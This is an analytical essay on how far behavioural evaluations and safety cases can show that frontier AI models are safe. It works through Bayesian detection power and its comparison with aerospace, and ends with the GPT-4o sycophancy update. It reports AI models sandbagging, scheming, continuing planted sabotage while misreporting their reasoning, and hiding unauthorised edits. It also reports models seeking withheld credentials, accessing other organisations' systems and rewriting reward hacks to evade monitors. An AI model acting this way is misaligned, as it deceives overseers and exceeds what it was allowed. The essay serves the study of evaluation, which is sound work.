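"Very low" is Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement, not a measurement. They wrote in 2024, describe themselves as outsiders to AI research, and have in mind systems that must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Almost any set of tests is weak by that standard. Some professional model evaluators are more positive about particular conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He also said it was very difficult to make sure that results are very informative beyond the settings of the test.

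Mallen's two remarks are compatible. A common tendency would probably have shown up in so much testing and use, but a rare failure in an unfamiliar setting might not have. A safety case for a powerful model has to cover such failures, so for that purpose Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict seems right. It is too harsh on more modest claims, such as that Astra oversteps its permissions less often than Sol.

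### The comparison with aerospace

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to safety cases that rest on tests finding no problems before release. Aerospace engineers also run tests, for example to see how propellers withstand bird strikes, but testing is only one of many steps in their argument. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept a test at the end without an account of the decisions made during development.

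They sketch an alternative in which, for each dangerous event, the developer argues separately about development, release and the period after release. Suppose the danger is that a model will help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer first traces the capability to training data that covers the relevant science, and notes that there is too much of this data to remove it all. It then trains the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, and trains it further to reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, it records the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it.

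A case like this would be better than a list of test scores, because it would show what the developer thought could go wrong and when, and a critic could challenge each decision. But the evidence that the training worked would still come from tests. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research as an example of an argument for reduced risk. In tests, the further training cut the rate of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%.

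The same researchers partly acknowledge this difficulty. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) says that the complex way developers make general-purpose models can exceed the limits of established assurance methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) still says that safety cases for frontier models should keep older norms such as traceability. A developer can provide some traceability by linking a requirement to a training decision and that decision to a test. In an autopilot, the developer could also trace these links through the code, but nobody can yet trace them through a frontier model's weights.

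### What partial design knowledge can do

Some of the evidence about a frontier model also comes from sources other than its behaviour. Its developers chose the architecture, the training objective and the data, and engineers can inspect the software around the model as they would any other program. This knowledge can serve some of the purposes that a full design serves for an autopilot.

Evidence about the software around a neural network can rule out some actions. A language model on its own only produces text, and can't send an email unless other software lets it. When Astra attacked targets in AISI's simulations, the testers knew that it had harmed nobody, because no real network was within reach. That conclusion is true whatever the weights contain, provided the surrounding software is sound. This condition doesn't always hold. OpenAI had to tighten its controls on training and testing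 after earlier models attacked the company Hugging Face and exposed weaknesses in those controls.

Knowing how a model was trained can also rule out possible causes of its behaviour. Astra is better than earlier models at controlling the reasoning it writes down before answering, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by grading the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause it. It is still investigating the cause.

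Partial knowledge is least helpful for predicting behaviour in untested conditions. Unlike an engineer who knows an autopilot's control formula, Astra's developers can't tell from the weights which new situations the model will treat like the ones they tested. They can check whether a situation resembles the training data, but this is only a rough guide. Rushby suggests reducing the testing of aircraft software by arguing that the software is probably perfect. Astra's developers can't make that argument, because OpenAI has already seen Astra, in simulation, change a safeguard on live software so that it could finish a task.

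They are in a better position when choosing tests. OpenAI knew that the models in the Hugging Face incident had been working on extremely hard hacking problems, so it planted a forbidden shortcut in the software around similar problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. But the idea for this test came from a past incident, whereas an autopilot's specification might have pointed to the danger before anything went wrong.

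Finally, training records can refute a safety claim without anyone having to make the model fail or understand its weights. If a developer claimed that GPT-5.2 could resist new kinds of hidden instruction because it had passed the tests, a critic could answer that the tests came from the training data. But to check Astra's results in the same way, a critic outside OpenAI would need far more of the training record than the company has published.

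## How much does an evaluation that finds nothing prove?

In OpenAI's test, Astra never tried to get around Auto-review. When evaluators look for a problem and don't find it, either the model doesn't have the problem or they missed it. To judge which is more likely, an assessor needs to know the evaluation's detection power, which is the probability that it would find the problem in a model that had it.

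### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clean result should lower an estimate of the risk. Let *p* be the probability, before the evaluation, that the model has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the detection power. To keep the formula simple, assume there are no false alarms, so that a model without the flaw always gets a clean result. A model with the flaw gets one with probability 1 − *d*. After a clean result, the probability that the model is flawed is therefore

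*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the evaluation has no chance of finding the flaw, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 10%. If *d* is 50%, the probability falls to about 5.3%, and if *d* is 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. The evaluators would report finding nothing in all three cases.

An evaluation's chance of detecting a flaw depends on the flaw as well as the evaluation. A test that nearly always exposes a model that insults its users may be useless against one that plants bugs in code. Rare misbehavior is also harder to detect. If a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000, evaluators who watch 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Similar arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from a long series of trials without a failure.

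### Conspicuous and concealed flaws

Now divide the 10% into two parts. Say there is an 8% chance that the model has a conspicuous flaw, which a battery of tests would detect 95% of the time, and a 2% chance that it has a concealed flaw, which the battery would detect only 5% of the time. The probability of a clean result is

0.90 + (0.08 × 0.05) + (0.02 × 0.95) = 0.923

The probability of a clean result is 0.923, of which flawed models account for 0.023, so the probability of a flaw after a clean result is 0.023/0.923, or about 2.5%. The table also shows what happens if a second, equally powerful battery of tests finds nothing.

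| | Before testing | After one clean battery | After two clean batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous flaw | 8% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Concealed flaw | 2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Any serious flaw | 10% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The first battery of tests removes nearly all the risk from conspicuous flaws but none of the risk from concealed ones. Concealed flaws therefore go from a fifth of the original risk to more than four fifths of what remains.

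The second battery helps much less than one might expect. After two clean results the risk is still 2%, because most of the flaws that the first battery misses are ones that the second is also bad at finding. If each battery's average detection power of 77% applied equally to every flaw, the risk would be about 0.6%. Even ten clean batteries would leave about 1.3%. Improving the first battery would be far more efficient. If it could detect concealed flaws half the time, a single clean result would leave a risk of 1.5%, about the same as seven clean results from the original batteries.

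Even this calculation overstates how much the second battery helps, because it assumes that the batteries miss flaws independently. Two batteries from the same team probably miss some of the same flaws, just as one blockage can disable two relief valves on the same inlet pipe. If the second battery missed every flaw that the first one missed, the risk would stay at 2.5%.

All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the one that is hardest to estimate. An assessor who starts with a 0.2% chance of a concealed flaw, instead of 2%, will end up at about 0.6% after one clean battery. The two assessors will still disagree after the test because it rarely finds concealed flaws.

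Weak detection can also hide a decline from one model to the next. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for this. If *C* of a system's actions are sound, *U* are failures that nobody has noticed, and an audit finds a fraction *d* of the failures, then the average audited score is about *C*/(*C* + *dU*), while the true score is *C*/(*C* + *U*). Suppose a model takes 900 sound actions and fails 50 times, and the audit finds 40% of the failures, or 20. The audited score is then 97.8%. Suppose the next model also takes 900 sound actions but fails 200 times, and its failures are better hidden, so the audit finds only 10% of them. That is again 20 failures, so the audited score stays the same, but the true score has fallen from 94.7% to 81.8%.

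This result applies to audits that add newly found failures to a list of known ones. An audit that samples only the hardest cases can make a system look worse than it is. Anyone who knew the detection power could also correct the score, since 20 failures found at 10% power suggest about 200 in total.

### How evaluators estimate detection power

An engineer can often judge a set of tests by checking a diagram of the code for what they leave untried. Nobody can draw such a diagram for a frontier model, so evaluators have to judge their methods by planting flaws and counting how many the methods find. Researchers call a model they deliberately train to misbehave a "model organism". *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques.

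Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the dangers posed by its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes several measurements of this type. Anthropic uses other AI models to monitor its models when staff give them work. It tested one of these monitors on records from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret harmful task alongside its assigned one. The monitor flagged 97% of the attempts in which the model reasoned at length. But someone at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system, and the monitor flagged almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. So the monitor's detection power ranged from nearly 100% to nearly zero, depending on what it had to detect.

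Anthropic found a similar range in the monitor it uses during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model its reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the hacks to be harder to notice. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model brought about 40% of these hacks below it. Anthropic considers those conditions unrealistically harsh, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

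Planting flaws is the best method available, but evaluators who use it are still judging behavioural tests by behavioural evidence. It also measures detection power only for flaws that someone thought to plant. If misalignment that arises by accident looks different, the measured figure may be badly wrong.

### Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only a small group of customers, but its own staff used the model heavily, including for tasks that took hours or days. The update concludes that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though higher than for earlier models.

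Anthropic's assessment found that the model sometimes ignored instructions or common sense when an obstacle kept it from finishing a task, but found no sign that it was consistently pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic considers three explanations for the lack of evidence: the model has no dangerous tendencies that Anthropic doesn't know about, it has some and deliberately hid them, or it has some that the assessment didn't bring out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic argues that the last two are unlikely and concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies.

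In Bayesian terms, Anthropic argues that its detection power was high and that *p* was low to begin with. It gives two reasons for the low *p*. It had searched its training tasks for any that would reward a model for seeking power and found none that worried it, and earlier Claude models had shown no warning signs of dangerous aims after release. Anthropic gave the record of earlier models less weight than in previous reports, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than they were.

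To show that the model couldn't have hidden its tendencies, Anthropic tested how well it keeps secrets. In SHADE-Arena, when it wrote out long chains of reasoning, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, Anthropic gave the model a password to keep secret, and an AI interrogator tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models could reliably keep the password secret. Anthropic points out that these tests may be unrealistically hard because the secret is in the model's instructions, which may make it easy to let slip. A hidden aim that came from training might be easier to conceal.

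A more awkward problem with these tests is that a model that was hiding something would have a reason to do badly on them.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing a task worse than one can. A model might sandbag if it reasoned that a high score would bring tighter restrictions. A low score from sandbagging looks the same as a low score from inability, so an evaluator who trusts the score will conclude that the model can't do something it can. An assessor of an autopilot doesn't face this problem, because the assessor can look for a function in the code even if the autopilot doesn't perform it during a test.

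Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's low scores. Results on the secret-task tests improved plausibly from one model to the next. To fake that trend, Mythos Preview would have had to beat its predecessors by a small, believable margin, probably without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. Anthropic also tested a version trained to refuse fewer harmful requests, and it did no better.

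Some of the evidence points the other way. Mythos Preview did worse than its less capable predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on the password test and on a test of whether a model can perform an action at a chosen low rate, which Anthropic calls surprising. In a separate test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately handed in a worse one to look less suspicious. This happened in a single transcript, but it is an example of the behaviour that the argument needs to rule out.

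Further training on the secret-keeping tasks could show whether the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but Anthropic didn't do this because it believed that training a model directly against a monitor would make it better at evading monitors. The company says it can't rule out sandbagging and is less confident than it was for earlier models. That seems fair, because the argument that the model couldn't have hidden a flaw partly assumes that it didn't sandbag on these tasks. The trend across models and the experience of staff provide some independent support for the argument.

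### The audit that missed a planted flaw

Anthropic has also tried its whole auditing process on model organisms. In the latest of four exercises, it trained a model to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit failed to detect this behaviour, even though Anthropic hadn't trained the model to deny or disguise it.

The audits found the misaligned models in all the earlier exercises. But only one of those exercises, an audit of a model with a hidden objective, involved extensive work by Anthropic to make the flaw hard to discover. In related research, a fully automated version of the audit was run on models instructed to behave oddly, and it identified the odd behaviour in seven cases out of ten.

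Anthropic says the miss is consistent with its claims, since it had always allowed that an audit might overlook behaviour that rarely or never appears under audit conditions. It also says that its monitoring did detect the bugs, and that the behaviour would not have arisen in the way its staff then used models. Both points are relevant. Monitoring and the audit tend to miss different things, so the combination is much better than two audits would have been. But monitoring works only after the model has started doing damage, and the way staff use models can change. Anthropic itself identifies the introduction of a new tool as a possible trigger.

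### What a 24-hour review missed

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours of testing before letting staff use it as an agent with access to internal systems. According to Anthropic's system card, specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They looked for sandbagging, replayed a week of real coding requests, and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence that the model consistently pursued aims of its own, and recommended that internal use go ahead.

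Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, when it monitored the model in use. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version published internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. A researcher asked another to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. After finding a way to edit files without permission, one version also made sure that its edits wouldn't appear in the change history.

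None of this refutes the review's finding. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal. But staff needed to know whether the model was safe to use with their systems, and the review had covered a narrower question. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them.

The system card gives several reasons for the miss. The automated auditor is poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. The behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many sessions to see it. Only a few people had access, and they tried fewer kinds of task than the whole staff later did. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic could fix some of these problems without understanding the model any better, for example by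 testing for longer.

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none by the final version. Because cover-ups were already so rare, finding none doesn't show that they stopped. If the final version still produced one per million transcripts on average, a sample of a million would have a 37% chance of containing none.

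Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude from this episode that developers should still evaluate models before deployment but rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is sensible where early mistakes are recoverable, but it helps less against a failure that does irreversible damage the first time.

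### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

Someone can think Mythos Preview was probably safe enough without being convinced by Anthropic's reasons. Alexa Pan criticised Anthropic's argument in July 2026 but agreed with its conclusion because of what she thought likely before considering the test results. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, was confident that Anthropic had judged the model's alignment correctly, but less confident than Anthropic was, and "getting less confident fast".

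The worked example shows why such a position is coherent. An assessor who starts out thinking concealed flaws are very unlikely will end up with a low probability of them almost regardless of how good the tests are. The safety case then rests on the prior, which should be justified as carefully as the tests.

Later events weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for a low prior, which was that earlier models had shown no warning signs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. The search missed another set of transcripts, and when Anthropic examined these in August, it found a fourth incident. That incident happened in January, three months before the risk update appeared, and involved an early version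 of Claude Opus 4.6.

The incident shows that a serious event could go unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had dangerous aims of its own, which Anthropic had said it would expect to notice. Anthropic had acknowledged in the update that its main monitoring system didn't cover most evaluations. How much an absence of warning signs proves depends on how thorough the search was.

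### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a clean result weak evidence of safety. An evaluation that is very likely to catch a problem in an unsuspecting model may have almost no chance of catching it in a model that notices the test and behaves well until it ends.

Models often notice that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often models engaged in "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee them. They found it in 62% to 76% of samples from conventional alignment tests and in 0.12% of samples from real use. When they had a model write new endings to real conversations, as OpenAI later did with Astra, the rate was much closer to that of real use. OpenAI also reports, in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for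 training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), that metagaming increased over parts of the training of o3 and newer models.

Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were deployed still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised their estimates further.

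Even if a model never mentions being tested, evaluators can't assume it is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier scored a test prompt as more test-like than a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model organism trained to add labels called type hints to its Python code in evaluations but not in real use. It sometimes adds them without mentioning that it is in an evaluation.

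A common precaution is to discard tests that the model seems to recognize as tests. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), evaluators ran 320 automated audits per model and discarded those in which a judge model rated the audited model as aware of the test. This is better than counting them, but the judge can't reliably detect awareness that the model never expresses. One outside evaluator went further and declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

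Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its text, and estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was in a test without writing this down. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, test awareness rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown. The remaining transcripts may therefore be the ones that matter least, and provide less evidence than a random 71% would.

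Anthropic tried to get around this by suppressing the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness and running the tests again. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The result for deception is somewhat reassuring, but as with the original tests, it is unclear how reliably the new ones would detect a problem. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when a situation seems real. The company relies mainly on records of actual work by its staff, which avoid the problem of evaluation awareness because they aren't tests, but they contain fewer strange and extreme situations than an audit can create.

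### The British sabotage tests

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model worked alone as a research agent inside an AI company. In some of them, the research threatened the model's own continued operation. AISI tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, together with two older models, and found no case in which any of them started to sabotage the research. An AI grader had reported a few cases, but human reviewers concluded that it was mistaken. AISI's tests also produced a more worrying result.

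AISI then gave the models a work history in which another model had begun a sabotage attempt, to see whether they would correct it or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning contradicted what it presented to the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why the rates differ.

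The continuation tests show that AISI's graders can recognise sabotage when a model commits it, which rules out one explanation for the clean result in the other tests. They don't show that the original scenarios would have led a model inclined to sabotage to commit it, or that such a model would have treated them as real. When asked, all the models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from records of real use. AISI advises caution for this reason and because it tested a limited number of situations.

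### When tests make models look worse

Models can behave worse in an evaluation than in real use, even when they often recognize that they are being evaluated. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in test cases and in similar records of real use from Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57% to 84% of the test cases, and in only 5% to 24% of the real ones.

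Models succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, but the results depended on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

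*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites another study, by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which artificially raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested made some safer and others less safe. More often, models that mention being tested behave better. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they think researchers want them to, which would make that misbehaviour a false alarm.

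Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. A clean result is more convincing when the test makes models behave worse than usual. But in Hsu and Arnesen's data, the models that understood the test did best, so a test that was too harsh could become too lenient as models get better at guessing what evaluators want.

OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi quotes, says the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra had. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test has the same detection power on a new model as they measured on an older one.

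### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result is most trustworthy when the same evaluation recently found the problem in a similar model. OpenAI's test with a forbidden shortcut readily exposed Sol's tendency to attack it, so Astra's clean result is good evidence that Astra lacks the tendency in that setting, unless Astra realized it was being tested and Sol didn't. AISI's clean result is harder to weigh because none of the models AISI tested began sabotage unprompted.

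If no existing model has the problem, evaluators can train one that does, preferably about as capable as the model they want to assess. The people looking for the problem shouldn't know what it is. It should also be as hard to find as the problems the safety case is meant to rule out. Anthropic's success with overtly misaligned models is weak evidence that it would catch a model that misbehaves only after several sessions with one memory file.

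Evaluators must also create the conditions in which the flaw would appear and maintain them for long enough. A short conversation can be a good test of whether a model will insult someone, but it can't show what the model will do ten hours into a programming task with access to live systems. Monitoring real use is usually a better way to find that out, provided the monitors would recognise the behaviour and the first occurrence isn't catastrophic.

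A second evaluation that finds nothing adds the most evidence when its method has different blind spots from the first. Anthropic's monitoring caught the planted bugs that its audit missed, whereas another audit of the same kind might well have missed them again. Inspecting the training data, as Anthropic also did, can help for the same reason, since a model can't change what it was trained on by behaving well during a test.

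OpenAI plans to make its auditing agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The agents have already found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones, so they can find some serious problems. Outside assessors can judge the agents' clean results much better if OpenAI publishes which flaws it planted to test them and how many they missed.

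## Does opacity make confirmation bias worse?

An evaluation's ability to detect problems depends partly on the people who choose the tests and interpret the results. If they already believe the model is safe, they may choose tests it is likely to pass, or blame an alarming result on a faulty test. People who assess aircraft can make the same mistakes, but a colleague who can check the aircraft's design drawings has a better chance of correcting them.

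### Leveson's criticism

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and thinks that making such an argument encourages confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so another argument for this will probably repeat what they already thought of. Leveson would rather have safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

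The bias could also spread to the regulator. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae (2014) summarised Leveson as saying that a regulator who receives such an argument tends to adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator's job is to oppose them. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs for American aircraft don't suffer from the bias "in spades", since they work for the manufacturers and so have strong reason to share their point of view. Ladkin's question is a good one, but it assumes that these engineers are unbiased, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

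Ladkin also objected that he knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases. If the arguments are identical, it is hard to see how the safety case could cause the bias. Leveson could answer that the certifiers also check a fixed list of measures, so their decision depends less on whether they find the argument persuasive.

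Ladkin and Leveson also disagreed about what confirmation bias is. Ladkin used the term only for a belief that grows stronger because the believer acts on it, and he thought it hard to accuse people of bias if they reach the truth. Leveson (2014) replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that psychologists don't define it that way. Her argument is stronger, because an assessor who approves every aircraft without reading anything is a bad assessor despite being right about all the safe ones.

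Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, admitted in the same discussion to starting each one intending to argue that the system was safe, and wondered who would start one otherwise. White doubted that this was bias, and it need not be, since a defence lawyer also starts with a conclusion. But a trial also has a prosecutor, and most defenders of safety cases say that someone should likewise argue against each case.

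In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms for ten years, accepts what Leveson says about confirmation bias but replies that it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) makes this partly the job of the safety case's author, who should also ask why the system might be unsafe. Both approaches need someone to look for faults and something that person can examine to find them.

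### The evidence of bias in safety cases

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures don't support her claim. He cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies to identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. But the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have spent months writing a safety case may be inclined to believe that it helped. Wilkinson also says that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

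Other researchers have looked for errors in the arguments themselves. In an early version of *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and concluded that logical fallacies were common enough to matter and followed recurring themes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a fuller version in 2006 to help engineers find and remove such fallacies.

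This is evidence of bad reasoning, but only weak evidence of bias. An engineer can draw a bad inference through haste or inexperience. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes another possible cause, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. The fallacies all favour safety, but that adds little evidence of bias. Every argument in a safety case is meant to show that the system is safe, so a mistake in one will nearly always favour that conclusion, whatever caused it.

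An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant ten faults in the description of a system, then ask one group of engineers to use the description to argue that the system is safe and another group to argue that it is unsafe. If Leveson's theory is right, the first group will miss more of the faults. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on safety cases.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on a narrower question, whether the notation engineers use to set out a safety argument influences its structure. The software company BlackBerry QNX claims "some evidence" that one popular notation, which starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe, leads to confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave had the same worry about such diagrams. Even if notation greatly affects structure, that would not show that it leads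 assessors to approve more unsafe systems. Hobbs also says researchers have demonstrated that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, but this claim is much stronger than the published evidence can support.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are more cautious in *Safety Cases*, although they work on safety cases and might be expected to defend them. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of the question relied on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, which contained very little systematic empirical work. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities are no better tested, presumably including the alternatives Leveson prefers.

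So the claim that opacity makes confirmation bias worse is untested, and it builds on an earlier one that is plausible but barely tested. The case for it has to rest mainly on reasoning about how the bias would work.

### How opacity could help a bias survive

Suppose a test gives a model the chance to lie to a user to finish a task, and the model tells the truth. The model may be disinclined to lie, may not have noticed that a lie would help, or may have realised it was being tested. A developer who expects the model to be honest will naturally think of the first explanation, which fits the result.

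An engineer can face the same ambiguity with an autopilot. Suppose it holds its altitude after somebody disables a sensor. The software may have switched to the backup sensor, as it should, or it may have kept using the disabled one, which had frozen at a nearly correct reading. The engineer can check the code and the log to see which sensor the software was using. If he wrongly favours the first explanation, a colleague can use them to show him that it is false. The developer's colleague can object that the model may have recognised the test, but has no code or log that would settle the matter.

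The developer also chooses the tests and decides when to stop testing. So does a manufacturer of aircraft software, but the coverage criterion sets a minimum that doesn't depend on how confident the manufacturer feels. Frontier models have no such minimum, so a team that isn't worried can reasonably say it has done enough, even though a worried team could always think of another test.

A developer may also dismiss an alarming result as an artefact of the test. Often this is correct, because the scenario was unrealistic, the instructions were unclear or the grader was mistaken. AISI's reviewers rejected the few cases of sabotage that an AI grader reported, and they may well have been right. But people may look for such explanations only when they dislike the result. To be even-handed, reviewers would have to examine some of the transcripts that the grader passed as carefully as the ones it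 flagged.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage this could do without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of exposing a flawed model. If the test raises an alarm, the team finds something wrong with it, revises it and runs it again, making up to three attempts in all and stopping at the first clean result. If the attempts are independent, a flawed model will get a clean result with probability

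1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875

The test's chance of detecting an existing flaw has fallen from 50% to 12.5%. If the probability of a flaw was 10% before testing, a clean result now lowers it only to about 8.9%, rather than 5.3%. An assessor who sees only the final version of the test will not know which figure to use.

The team may have had a good reason for each revision. An autopilot engineer who blames the test rig can trace its wiring and show that a loose connection caused the alarm, but a neural network developer who blames an unrealistic scenario usually has to run a more realistic one, and its result can be disputed in the same way.

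Even a slight bias can matter, because a safety case contains many judgements. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analysed a small fragment of an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. If a slightly optimistic assessor puts each component at 99.3% when the evidence justifies only 97%, the justified confidence in the conclusion is 0.97<sup>7</sup>, or about 81%. That leaves a 19% chance that the argument is wrong, almost four times the assessor's estimate of 5%. This assumes that the components are independent. A full safety case would have many more than seven.

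More testing will not necessarily correct the optimism. *Probative Blindness* uses its title as the term for safety activity that raises people's confidence more than the evidence it produces about real problems justifies. An example would be another thousand runs of a test that can't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. The effort involved makes it easy to feel that the runs must have established something.

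These arguments explain how opacity could protect a bias from correction, but they give much less reason to think that opacity creates the bias. The bias probably comes from deadlines, money and pride in one's work, which also affect aircraft makers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noted in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By 29 April it was withdrawing the update.

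OpenAI then published a postmortem describing the evidence it had before the release. Its offline evaluations, which don't involve real users, generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off".

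None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and an unfavourable impression that nobody could state precisely. It released the update, and in a passage quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*, it asks whether it should have held the update back "despite positive evaluations and A/B test results".

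Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. OpenAI largely agreed, admitting that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important" and had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

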